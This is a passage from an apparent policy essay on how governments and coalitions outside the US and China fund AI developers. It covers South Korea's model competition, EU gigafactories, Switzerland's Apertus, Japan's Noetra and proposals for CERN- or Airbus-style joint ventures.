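Restraint has some political support. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon backed the idea, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.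 However, its model has only two players, and the paper leaves larger groups to future work.

### Which danger, and what kind of newcomer

Much depends on whether the greater danger is misuse, in which someone uses AI to seize lasting power, or loss of control over AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a third frontier centre would halve the risk of misuse but raise the risk of loss of control by two fifths. If both risks start at 10 percent, their sum falls slightly, from 20 to 19 percent. If misuse starts at 20 percent and loss of control at 5, the sum falls from 25 to 17. If those starting figures are reversed, it rises from 25 to 30.5. People who agree about a third centre's effects could therefore still disagree about whether to fund it.

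What the newcomer does matters as much:

| What the newcomer does | If misuse of power is the main danger | If loss of control is the main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Races at the frontier | Probably safer, if it is near the leaders and independent of them | More dangerous, unless a shared limit also binds it |
| Works on safety or neglected methods | Little direct protection | Safer, if the leaders adopt what it finds |

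LawZero's work on AI without goals of its own belongs in the second row. It could not stop Washington or Beijing from abusing a lead, but it does not add another competitor to the race. But even safety research can encourage racing. In Gan's scenario, more productive safety research lowers the risk, but the companies respond by racing faster, which cancels about a quarter to a third of the benefit.

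## Can public money sustain independent developers?

A developer working on neglected methods may earn nothing for years, and one competing at the frontier must spend billions before it can earn the money back. Private investors have put most of their money into American companies, so developers elsewhere often turn to governments for funding.

Governments fund AI developers to match the frontier, to build a usable national capability, or to support approaches that the market neglects, and they often confuse these goals. A usable national capability means having people who can train a model, and a model that hospitals and ministries can run without anyone's permission. A model two years behind the leaders fails to match the frontier, but it may serve a hospital well enough.

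### What each form of support buys

| Form | What the money buys | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Staff, data and research | Work may stop when the grant ends |
| Public computing centre | Cheap or free chip time for many users | Chips age quickly, and users may lack data or staff |
| Equity | A share of a company and its profits | The state may be reluctant to let the company fail |
| Competition | A comparison of several teams before the largest spending | Losing can damage a good company's reputation |
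| Guaranteed purchase | Revenue that helps a company to borrow | The company still needs other customers |

Grants and free computing time suit neglected approaches because researchers don't have to promise a profit, while equity and guaranteed purchases suit companies that already have something to sell.

Advocates of "public AI" want a more permanent arrangement that treats models as public infrastructure, like libraries or broadcasters. An institution answerable to the public would control the model, anyone could use it, and no company could buy it and restrict access. A subsidised private company still has to please its investors and may sell itself to a larger rival. One risk of the public approach is that a government that controls the institution might also influence the model's answers about politics.

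### South Korea's competition

South Korea launched its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project in June 2025. The project aimed to reach at least 95 percent of the leading models' performance, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The science ministry chose five teams, lent them chips and planned to eliminate the weakest in stages.

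In January 2026 the ministry dropped the teams of Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver had used part of Alibaba's Qwen to process images, although the ministry wanted models built from scratch. The start-up Motif Technologies then joined the competition, but the ministry eliminated it in August, which left LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage.

The ministry later published the full results, reported in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026). The last column gives each model's score on the Artificial Analysis index, from *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026).

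| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 | 35 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 | 37 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 | 31 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 | 47 |

The ministry thus eliminated the model with the best benchmark results. Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world on the index and first among models from outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Officials said it was less usable and less widely applicable than the others. Motif would have overtaken LG if benchmarks had counted for more than about 55 percent of the total score instead of 40, with the other two parts in the same proportion.

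This was a reasonable choice for building a usable national capability, but a poor one for matching the frontier. Some people suspected that teams had tuned their models to the tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check, and it found no evidence of systematic memorisation, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*.

None of the four models clearly came close to the original target. A score of 47 would be 95 percent of the best model's score only if that score was below 50. By December the leading American model scored 65, although Artificial Analysis had changed the test by then. The government has since admitted that the arrival of Claude Mythos changed the competition, and science minister Bae Kyung-hoon has called the project's evaluation system outdated. The independent lawmaker Han Dong-hoon rejected this explanation, replying that American and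 Chinese AI was already advancing when the project began and that "what was lacking was our strategy".

### Korea's second attempt

The government now plans a separate frontier project, starting in March 2027, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money. This time it wants to buy equity so the public can share in any profits. It would spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won on training data, and the companies must match the state's investment, as Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. The chip budget works out at about $290,000 per chip, so it presumably also covers servers, networks and other costs.

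South Korea's parliament has to approve the money in December. The ministry will then choose a lead developer by tender, perhaps as early as February, according to 凤凰网's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026). Applicants can be a single company, a consortium or a new company set up for the purpose.

Korea will also keep the original competition and choose two finalists in February. They can join the frontier project or adapt their models for particular industries. Bae argues that many industrial users need a cheap, fast, secure and specialised model more than the largest one. Two academics doubt that the division will last. In Lee (2026), *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University predicts that companies and public bodies will use the frontier model if it succeeds. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warns against paying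 twice for the same data and wants the government to define "frontier", since the frontier will be different next year.

The frontier project is part of a much larger effort. *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Korea plans to spend about $16 billion on AI, chips and data centres in 2027, nearly double the previous amount. A fund of state and private money will also invest more than 10 trillion won in AI-related sectors that year, according to *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (The Korea Herald, 2026).

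### Europe's gigafactories

In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI. The advertised total is €30 billion, of which up to €10 billion would be public money, split about equally between the EU and member states. But Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reports that the EU has committed only about €1 billion so far. Another €4 billion depends on the EU budget for the years after 2027.

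Public funding for the EU's AI gigafactories is a promise to buy computing time, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains. Companies pay for the building and the chips. Once the centre is running, the EU buys time on it worth up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match that amount. If the equipment cost €3 billion, the EU would buy up to €510 million of time. An equal sum from the states would bring public purchases to €1.02 billion, or 34 percent of the equipment cost. The owners would need other customers to cover the rest, along with the cost of the building, staff and electricity.

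This protects taxpayers from paying for an unfinished centre but leaves the companies with most of the risk. By October the Commission had received no bids and had moved the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The head of Deutsche Telekom said he would bid only on certain conditions, because he expected a centre to be underused under the tender's terms. Yet Deutsche Telekom's smaller AI centre in Munich was sold out, and the company was spending nearly €250 million to expand it, as Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft*.

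Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton later formed a group to bid for a Nordic and Baltic centre (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). The Catalan government approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land for a site at Móra la Nova (Segre, 2026, *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d'IA*).

A gigafactory would give European companies somewhere nearby to train models, but they would still need staff, data and money to pay for computing time. The rules also let American cloud companies be the main early customers, and the services they sell from the site "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". Open Future sees a contradiction, because the EU wants to depend less on these companies. The arrangement could still help if the American customers pay for a centre that European developers later fill. The tender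 requires bidders to have a plan, with a timetable, for attracting a wider range of customers, but it can't guarantee that those customers will exist.

### Switzerland and India

Switzerland has spent far less and produced a more unusual model. EPFL and ETH Zurich, the two federal institutes of technology, trained Apertus on the national supercomputer and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. About 40 percent of the data was not in English.

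Apertus is "fully open", meaning that its developers published the training code, intermediate versions of the model and the means to reconstruct the training data, as well as the weights. They left out text from websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect it, even if the owners objected only after it was first collected. On general language tests, Apertus roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size, which was 14 months old by then. It was far behind the best Chinese open models in mathematics.

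India's AI mission has a budget of about 100 billion rupees ($1.14 billion) over five years. It subsidises computing time and supports tools for Indian languages, such as the translation platform Bhashini. The government also chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national language model. The first model Sarvam released after its selection, in May 2025, was adapted from Mistral Small, a French model. In February 2026 the company presented models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch.

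Singh and Sengupta (2025) warn in *Sovereign AI* that India could end up paying for chips and models without gaining control over how those models behave. They point to weak arrangements for updating models, correcting biases and checking behaviour after release. Their planning model also shows why chips alone may achieve little. Spending *x* on data produces a capacity of 1 − e^(−*ax*), so each extra rupee helps less than the last, and spending on computing works the same way. A country's control over its models gets a bonus proportional to the product of the two capacities, so a country that spends on computing but not on data gets no bonus.

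Suppose *a* is 1 and the country has two units of money. If it divides them equally, each capacity is 0.63 and the product is 0.40. If it spends nine tenths on computing, the product is 0.18 × 0.83 = 0.15. If it spends everything on computing, the product is zero. The values are invented, but the principle counts against programmes that buy data centres first and look for data and users later.

### A budget

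Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle may together invest more than $700 billion in 2026, according to Brookings.

| Programme | Public money per year | Time the five companies need to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for Korea's three remaining teams | About $180 million | 2 hours |
| India's mission | About $230 million | 3 hours |
| EU gigafactories, if the full €10 billion arrives over five years | About $2.3 billion | 29 hours |
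| Korea's frontier project, 2027 | About $3.5 billion | 44 hours |

No public programme can match spending on this scale. But most of the $700 billion pays for data centres that serve customers, including other companies, so it is a poor measure of what a new developer needs. OpenAI's planned $50 billion for compute in 2026 is a fairer comparison. Public funding for Korea's frontier project equals about 7 percent of that, or 14 percent if private investors match it.

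The cost of training a model at least one generation behind gives a more hopeful result. Korea values the chips for each team at 40 billion won ($30 million) for six months. For about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, this comes to almost $7 per chip per hour, or roughly $3 for the work of one older H100. If an H100 runs at 40 percent of its maximum speed, it does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The final training runs of four models would then cost roughly the following at today's price:

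| Model | Operations | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 (SK Telecom) | 2 × 10²⁴ | $4 million |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | 4 × 10²⁴ | $8 million |
| Apertus, larger version | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | $13 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10²⁶ | $1 billion |

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking nearly matched xAI's Grok 4, so the final training run of a comparable model could cost a government anywhere from millions of dollars to a billion, depending on how efficiently its developer works and how much it can learn from others. If experiments, failed runs, data and staff cost another three times as much, the total would be about $33 million by Moonshot's route and about $4 billion by xAI's. Korea's frontier project could afford either with private money, and each team in the original competition already gets chips worth nearly twice the lower total every year.

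A small budget can buy enough chips for a good follower, but the knowledge of how to use them takes longer to acquire. The Swiss model Apertus used more computation than Kimi K2 Thinking and came out only two months earlier, yet it was much less capable. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, had a more efficient mixture-of-experts design and much more experience with reinforcement learning. The Swiss team also accepted limits on its data that most companies don't.

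Keeping up with the frontier is harder than catching up once. If frontier costs keep growing at their recent rate, a team that needs $60 million a year now will need $480 million to $2.6 billion a year in three years to stay the same distance behind. Few public budgets grow that fast. A country that only wants a usable model can fall further behind, as long as the model still does what its users need.

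### Mistral's position

Former Google and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. It is the main European test of whether an AI developer can survive mostly on private money. Investors led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML put €1.7 billion into it in September 2025. Private investors have supplied most of its capital, though France's public investment bank owns a stake and the state is a customer. Singh and Sengupta's description of Mistral as publicly funded is therefore misleading.

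That €1.7 billion was a huge sum for a European start-up, but the five American companies spend about that much in a day. Mistral has since begun renting out computing capacity and running other developers' models for customers. Brookings describes Mistral's growing reliance on Nvidia for chips, and on Microsoft for finance and customers, as a sign of the pressure on a European company on its own.

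Hosting other developers' models could be a sensible strategy for Mistral. Customers who want a European supplier may care more about where their data goes and who can switch the service off than about having the best model. The revenue could also pay for research. But the more Mistral earns from other developers' models, the less reason it has to spend heavily on its own. A government that wants Mistral to keep training models may have to pay for that specifically, for example by buying models that meet its needs instead of buying general computing capacity.

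### Do publicly funded models differ?

| Model | Starting point | Method | What is distinctive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland) | From scratch | Standard transformer with some new training techniques | Public data and code, and very wide language coverage |
| A.X K1 (South Korea) | From scratch | Mixture of experts | Korean |
| Sarvam-M (India) | Mistral Small | Further training | Indian languages |
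| SEA-LION, recent versions (Singapore) | Mainly Google and Alibaba models | Further training | South-East Asian languages |

The publicly funded models hardly differ in method from American and Chinese ones, as one would expect when funding programmes judge them on the same tests used for other models. A Korean team with an unusual architecture and a score of 15 would have been eliminated in the first round, however promising its idea.

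The clearest gain from public funding is better performance in local languages. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that SEA-LION outperforms leading companies' models in Indonesian languages. This gain doesn't require building a model from scratch, since SEA-LION was adapted from an existing one. Adapting a model is cheaper, but it leaves the developer dependent on someone else for the next base model, and the adapted model may keep some of the original's refusals and other behaviors.

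A university can publish its training data and code because it doesn't have to sell the model, while a company that must match public investment with private money has more to lose by publishing them. Apertus is useful to researchers because its published data lets them trace where the model learned something, which they can't do with stronger open-weight models.

There is less evidence about values. One motive for Korea's programme was political. According to Yew and colleagues, GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan, which contradicts the Korean government's position. A Korean model can be trained to give the official answer, but this would show only that it follows its government on that subject. In comparisons of answers to ordinary questions, even French and Canadian models resembled other models more than people resemble each other.

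Little public money has gone to neglected methods. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is an exception. It set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. The five American companies spend about that much in an hour, so little would be wasted if the programme failed completely. Its results would be useful even to developers at the frontier.

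### Chips, champions and duplication

The most common objection is that these programmes swap one American supplier for another. Korea wants 10,000 Nvidia chips. Japan's Noetra project, which has support from a government agency and 44 companies and organisations, wants about 27,500 to build models for robots. Europe's gigafactories will also rely on American chips. The US government could delay deliveries or attach conditions to them.

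However, chip controls take effect more slowly than a cut-off from models, so a country that owned its chips and model weights would have time to find other suppliers or negotiate. In Korea, the ministry has also praised Upstage's collaboration with the local chip designer FuriosaAI. If Hooker is right about hardware, working with local chips could eventually lead to different methods as well as a different supplier.

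Another objection is that officials choose companies badly, or for political reasons. Motif's elimination is the obvious example. Vice-minister Ryu Je-myung said the competition had created a stigma for the losers, which could make it harder for them to raise money or find customers. In Spain, *719 millones para la gigafactoría* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), citing El País, criticizes the state for paying €719 million for 48 percent of the gigafactory company while private shareholders keep a majority. Telefónica, the builder ACS and Banco Santander will together hold 47 percent, according to *Telefónica, ACS y Santander controlarán el 47 % de la gigafactoría* (Revista Ejecutivos, 2026).

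A private majority may protect the centre from political interference, but it leaves the public with nearly half the risk and no final say. Korea's experience suggests some partial remedies. The ministry discussed the scoring rules with the teams in advance, published every score after Motif asked for them, and let a newcomer join halfway through. Outsiders can at least see how the ministry made its decisions, although this doesn't prove that they were good ones.

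National programmes also duplicate each other. Brookings criticises EU countries for competing over who hosts the computing centres, whose company leads and who gets the jobs. Seven sites sharing €30 billion get a little over €4 billion each, which may be too little for the largest training runs.

Some duplication is useful, because independent attempts can succeed where others fail and each project trains people to build models. The benefit comes from the differences between projects, such as local data, tests in local languages and unusual methods. Countries could share the expensive part and keep the rest separate, although joint projects have their own difficulties.

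Chinese open-weight models make it harder to justify paying for another general model, because better ones are already free. Brookings thinks their low cost weakens the commercial case for copying them, and prefers adapting foreign models where this is safe. A government could still defend the spending as insurance, since Beijing is considering limits on foreign access and a country that has never trained a model would struggle to start in a crisis. That would justify keeping a competent team and enough chips, but hardly spending billions to match the frontier.

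### Sovereignty as a product

Yew and colleagues argue that "sovereignty" has become something the dominant companies sell. Governments can now buy sovereign clouds, language models and "AI factories" full of Nvidia chips. The sellers have a large say in what the word means, and they will naturally choose a meaning they can supply.

They use the political scientist Stephen Krasner's four meanings of sovereignty to show what such products may leave out. A state may be called sovereign because it controls what crosses its borders, has effective authority at home, keeps outside powers from making decisions on its territory, or is recognised by other states. A German data centre that runs an American company's software helps Germany control what crosses its borders, but does much less to keep outside powers from making decisions there.

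The paper compares these deals with the twentieth-century oil concessions that gave British and American companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East. The host countries expected modernisation and growth but gave up much of their control over the oil. Yew and colleagues admit that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies came to buy a resource, whereas AI companies come to sell. But they suspect that AI companies may also take away something valuable, especially data, and they want governments to track where it goes.

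Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consultancy Accenture but write in a personal capacity, offer the best reply. Even the United States needs foreign minerals and factories, so no country would be sovereign if every foreign purchase counted as a loss of sovereignty. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a state decides which parts it must control and buys the rest abroad.

Both positions can be right, depending on the contract. Yew and colleagues suggest measuring how much technology a deal actually transfers. Governments could do this by asking whether, if the supplier left after five years, local staff could still run the system, retrain the model and replace the chips with another company's. A ministry that rents a "sovereign" version of an American chatbot could do almost none of this. The Swiss universities could do most of it with Apertus, although they too would need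 new chips from somewhere.

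## Could several countries build a third centre together?

No public programme outside the United States and China comes close to a frontier developer's budget, so many proposals would have several countries share the cost. Most copy one of four joint ventures: the physics laboratory CERN, the aircraft maker Airbus, the satellite operator Intelsat or the F-35 fighter programme.

| Model | Who pays | Who decides | Who may use the result | Does it aim at the frontier? |
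|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory (CERN) | Member governments | Members, with one vote each | Everyone, through publication | In research, not in products |
| Industrial company (Airbus) | Governments and companies, then customers | The company's owners | Customers, or anyone if the models are open | Yes, at least in chosen industries |
| Shared utility (Intelsat) | Members, according to their share | Mainly the United States | Members, and others on agreed terms | Yes |
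| US-led partnership (F-35) | The United States, allies and companies | The US government | The United States first, then allies | Yes |

Only a laboratory or a company of this kind could become a third centre. The other two would probably strengthen the American one.

### A laboratory or a company

Belfield (2024) recounts in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that CERN exists because particle accelerators became too expensive for universities and then for small European countries. Its members pay according to national income, and it publishes its results. Belfield thinks the comparison with AI holds for cost but fails for security, because accelerators have little military use and frontier models have a great deal. A laboratory that published everything would also give the US and China its best work, which would suit a project meant to spread neglected methods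 but defeat one meant to gain power.

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a similar project with the European Commission, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The non-profit laboratory will combine public computing time with private funding. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that private partners have promised €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

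EFAI will study new designs such as world models and have 100 million chip-hours a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026). About 11,400 chips running continuously would supply that. If each were as fast as an H100, together they could do about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations a year, enough for 35 final training runs the size of Kimi K2 Thinking's but only just over a quarter of one the size of Grok 4's. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had enough chips to do that year's work in two and a half days.

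That is too little to match the leaders by their own methods, but plenty to test unusual ones. Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that a country seeking real sovereignty must compete using methods already known to work, and calls anything else "sovereignty theatre". This is a strong objection if the aim is to protect against a cut-off in the next few years, since world models may never replace today's models. It matters less if the aim is to widen the range of research.

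An "Airbus for AI" would compete more directly. Public AI proposes an international company that earns money while serving a public purpose. In an article carried by the Dhaka Courier, Jacob Taylor and Joshua Tan describe a jointly public and private laboratory that would pre-train a family of open base models. Anyone could then adapt the models, so countries that had paid nothing would also benefit.

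### Joining the United States

The US started Intelsat because it wanted a worldwide satellite network before the Soviet Union had one, and did not want the telephone company AT&T to monopolise the business. The US signed an agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in 1964, and the network covered every continent by 1969, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Members invested capital and paid for what they used. In return they got satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to the technical data.

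Each member's share of the vote depended on its use, which gave the United States 60.1 percent at first. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed votes from other members totalling 12.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them, so some European members had to agree. For budgets, contracts and launches, however, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. The other members could pass nothing without the United States.

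They accepted this partly because the United States promised to renegotiate, and new terms in 1973 capped its share of the vote at 40 percent. Forethought warns that the United States may be less willing to make such a promise about AI if it expects its lead to grow.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model to AI. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. Eight other founders, including Britain, Japan and Germany, would share 15 percent. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders, so any four of the other founders could block them. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The paper acknowledges that this would let the United States "entrench its dominance", and suggests that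 allies could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI" to get better terms.

Allies would have less say in the partnership that Belfield proposes. They would contribute money, chips, energy and researchers, but the data centres would be in the United States, and the US government would make the final decisions after consulting them. Allies could object or leave. The F-35 programme, which is notorious for delays and overspending, works in a similar way, with partners in three tiers according to how much they contribute.

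These arrangements could still be useful. Allies inside a joint project might be harder to cut off, and Belfield argues that rivals would have less reason to fear a surprise attack from a project that had to consult several governments. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which the first project to build AGI gains power over the whole world. It favours giving several governments fixed votes, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. But Brazil or Indonesia would still have only two suppliers to choose from, and the American project would have absorbed the countries best placed to create a third.

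### Modular sovereignty

In September 2026 Brookings proposed a less ambitious coalition of Europe, Japan, South Korea and others under the name "modular sovereignty". Members would share the parts of AI that need great scale and keep control of the rest. The plan has five main elements:

1. Members pay jointly for large training runs, computing centres, energy, testing and some data sets.
2. Each country's companies, universities and public bodies build their own applications on the shared models, and decide how to use them and in which languages.
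3. The coalition concentrates on industrial and physical AI, such as software for robots, power grids, hospitals, railways and ports.
4. Governments commit to buying a fixed share of certain products from members' suppliers, and open their tenders to one another.
5. Large spending decisions need a supermajority, technical decisions go to professionals, and members get access in return for what they contribute.

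The industrial focus avoids the field where American companies are strongest, but China is already ahead in robotics. It installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and has about 4.5 times as many in use as Japan. Brookings therefore expects the coalition to lose on price. The coalition would compete where customers care who controls the system, because a regulator may refuse to allow a Chinese controller in a water plant, however cheap it is. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes a similar opening in industries that need to trust an AI system before they use it widely.

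Factories could help train a shared model without handing over their data. In federated training, each factory trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the parameters, which a central computer combines. Competing companies that would never pool their records might agree to this.

Procurement may be the most practical part of the plan. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. Half a percent of that is €10 billion a year, equal to the total public funding the EU gigafactories may receive. Firm orders would help suppliers borrow, and early use would produce data for improving the models. World trade rules limit favouritism towards particular countries' suppliers, so Brookings would rely on the rules' security exceptions.

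If the coalition's models fell behind, buyers such as hospitals and railways would have to use worse products, and suppliers with guaranteed orders would have less reason to catch up. Short contracts with performance targets would reduce this problem, but they would also make banks less willing to lend.

Brookings doesn't specify the size of the supermajority or each member's share of the votes, and both affect who could block a decision. If Europe had half of the votes, Japan 30 percent and South Korea 20 percent, and large decisions needed two thirds, none could pass without Europe. Europe would need only one partner, so neither Japan nor South Korea could block a decision alone. If EU countries voted separately, perhaps no member would have a veto, but the project would have to satisfy many more governments.

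### Noetra as a starting point

Brookings proposes building the first joint project around Noetra, a Japanese company that began full-scale research in July 2026. Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda lead its 44 investors. According to The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots*, Noetra is a private consortium but depends heavily on public money. The programme behind it is worth 1 trillion yen (roughly $6 billion), with 387 billion yen in the first year (IDC, 2026).

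*日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026) reports that Noetra's president wants to offer the world a "third option" besides American and Chinese AI. The company plans to build a language and reasoning model first, then one that also handles images, video and sound by fiscal 2028. By fiscal 2030, it hopes to have a model that represents space and other physical properties well enough to work in the real world.

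For now Noetra will use existing Japanese data centres. Its own data centre, with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, should open in June 2028, according to Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*. Nvidia (2026) gives the new centre's capacity as 140 megawatts, about 7 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. That may be enough for good robot models, but it would not put Noetra at the frontier of general AI.

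Like the South Korean and European programmes, Noetra depends on American chips, and IDC calls the arrangement "A Sovereignty Built on Dependence". Brookings suggests that members buy and stockpile chips together, support manufacturers such as Japan's Rapidus and South Korea's Samsung, and keep open-weight models in reserve. It accepts that none of this would close the gap in computing power.

Noetra would also have to become less focused on Japan. It plans to share its trained weights broadly with domestic developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure*, and its investors include the Japanese robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa. A German or Korean robot maker would want firm rights to the models before helping to improve a system that its competitors partly own.

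### Why Airbus succeeded and Gaia-X did not

Airbus was a company with its own finances, a duty to deliver aircraft and binding orders from its first customers. Gaia-X, a 2019 Franco-German plan to link European cloud services, had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one organisation had to deliver. According to Brookings, these differences are why Gaia-X spent years on standards and pilot projects without producing a rival to the American cloud companies.

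Airbus also found a gap in the market. Its first airliner, the A300, was the first wide-body jet with only two engines, and Boeing sold nothing like it. Modular sovereignty looks for a similar gap in critical industries.

The comparison with Airbus is weaker on cost and time. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after its founding. The governments backing it could be patient because an airliner sells for decades. A frontier model is out of date within months, and the cost of developing one rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Ten countries with equal budgets would have ten times as much money together as each has alone, but at that rate costs would also rise tenfold in about two to three years.

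The work is also harder to share than it was at Airbus, which could make wings in Britain and fuselage sections in Germany, giving each government jobs to show its voters. A large training run is easiest to do in one place because thousands of chips constantly exchange results. The countries without the data centre would need some other reward, such as guaranteed computing time or contracts for applications.

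The lesson from Gaia-X is more reliable, because unclear responsibility can ruin almost any project. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) reports that eight European groups, including Mistral, Airbus and BMW, promised in early December 2026 to speed up AI development together. The pledge will matter if one of them becomes responsible for a product that customers have ordered. Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha announced a simpler partnership, between just two companies, in April, according to Fortune (2026).

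### Money, rivals and Washington

Brookings estimates that a credible effort in industrial AI would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, for energy, chips and installation in factories as well as models. Spending $300 billion over five years, for example, would come to $60 billion a year, slightly more than OpenAI alone plans to spend on compute in 2026.

Current programmes are far smaller. Nineteen EU countries have started a joint industrial AI project worth more than €10 billion (Krempl, 2026, *Europe's billion-euro offensive*). Adding EFAI, all the public money for the gigafactories, Noetra's programme and South Korea's planned frontier project gives about $34 billion, roughly a ninth of the total. Europe could borrow the rest, and Brookings proposes a special bond. But the EU's long-term budget needs every member's consent, repayments on its pandemic borrowing begin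 in 2028, and opponents would probably challenge new joint borrowing in court.

The likely members are also rivals. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, recalls that in 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own suppliers. In a joint project, the two countries would have to depend on each other for something more important. Liu prefers small coalitions around complementary skills, such as optical components for AI chips. These would be easier to agree on but would give members bargaining power, not a model of their own.

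Delay may do as much damage as lack of money. The first gigafactories, like Noetra's data centre, should open around mid-2028. If recent growth continues, frontier costs will have risen roughly three- to sevenfold by then. *Frontier AI initiative*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, described a Franco-German project with the Commission that was due to start in the first quarter of 2026. That project probably became EFAI, in which case the launch alone was about eight months late.

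The US government could discourage countries from taking part by attaching conditions to chip licences and cloud contracts, imposing tariffs on semiconductors or using its military alliances as leverage. Its draft letter to the signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement warned against "duplicative initiatives" without naming China, and Brookings notes that the wording could also cover a project involving only US allies.

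The coalition would have some protection against American pressure, because American companies need Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory and Japanese materials. Brookings advises members not to present this dependence as a threat. Belfield thinks withholding these supplies could make a project without the United States more credible, but doubts Japan or South Korea would risk losing American military protection. A coalition that bought Nvidia chips and mainly displaced Chinese equipment would probably meet less resistance than one that tried to replace OpenAI.

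An industrial coalition is therefore more feasible than a joint frontier developer, which would need more money each year and would add another competitor to a dangerous race. But the coalition would protect its members less. Though their power grids and railways might keep running during a cut-off, their programmers and scientists would still lose access to the best general models.

### One approach or several

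A joint company would probably add one approach. Members would pay for one expensive base model, and their engineers would choose the method most likely to work. National applications would add languages and specialised skills, but any error in the base model could affect them all. Pooling would reduce variety if the countries would otherwise have funded several independent methods. But most of their national models use standard designs, so the loss would be small.

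CERN is an example of how countries can share equipment without sharing every idea. Its largest accelerator serves two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS. Separate teams designed them differently so that each could check the other's results, and both found the Higgs boson in 2012. Countries could likewise buy chips together for an AI laboratory and give them to competing teams.

EFAI could do this. If it divided its yearly computing time equally among five teams, each would have enough for about seven final training runs the size of Kimi K2 Thinking's. A team could then fail several times and still have enough computing time for another run.

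## What can countries do without building frontier models?

Most countries cannot afford a frontier project of their own or a large share in a joint one. They can run other people's models on their own computers, bargain for access, regulate what companies sell them, or pay to make models work better in their languages. Few of these measures address both the power of the US and China and the narrow range of approaches to AI.

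| Measure | Does it reduce the two countries' power? | Does it widen the range of approaches? |
|---|---|---|
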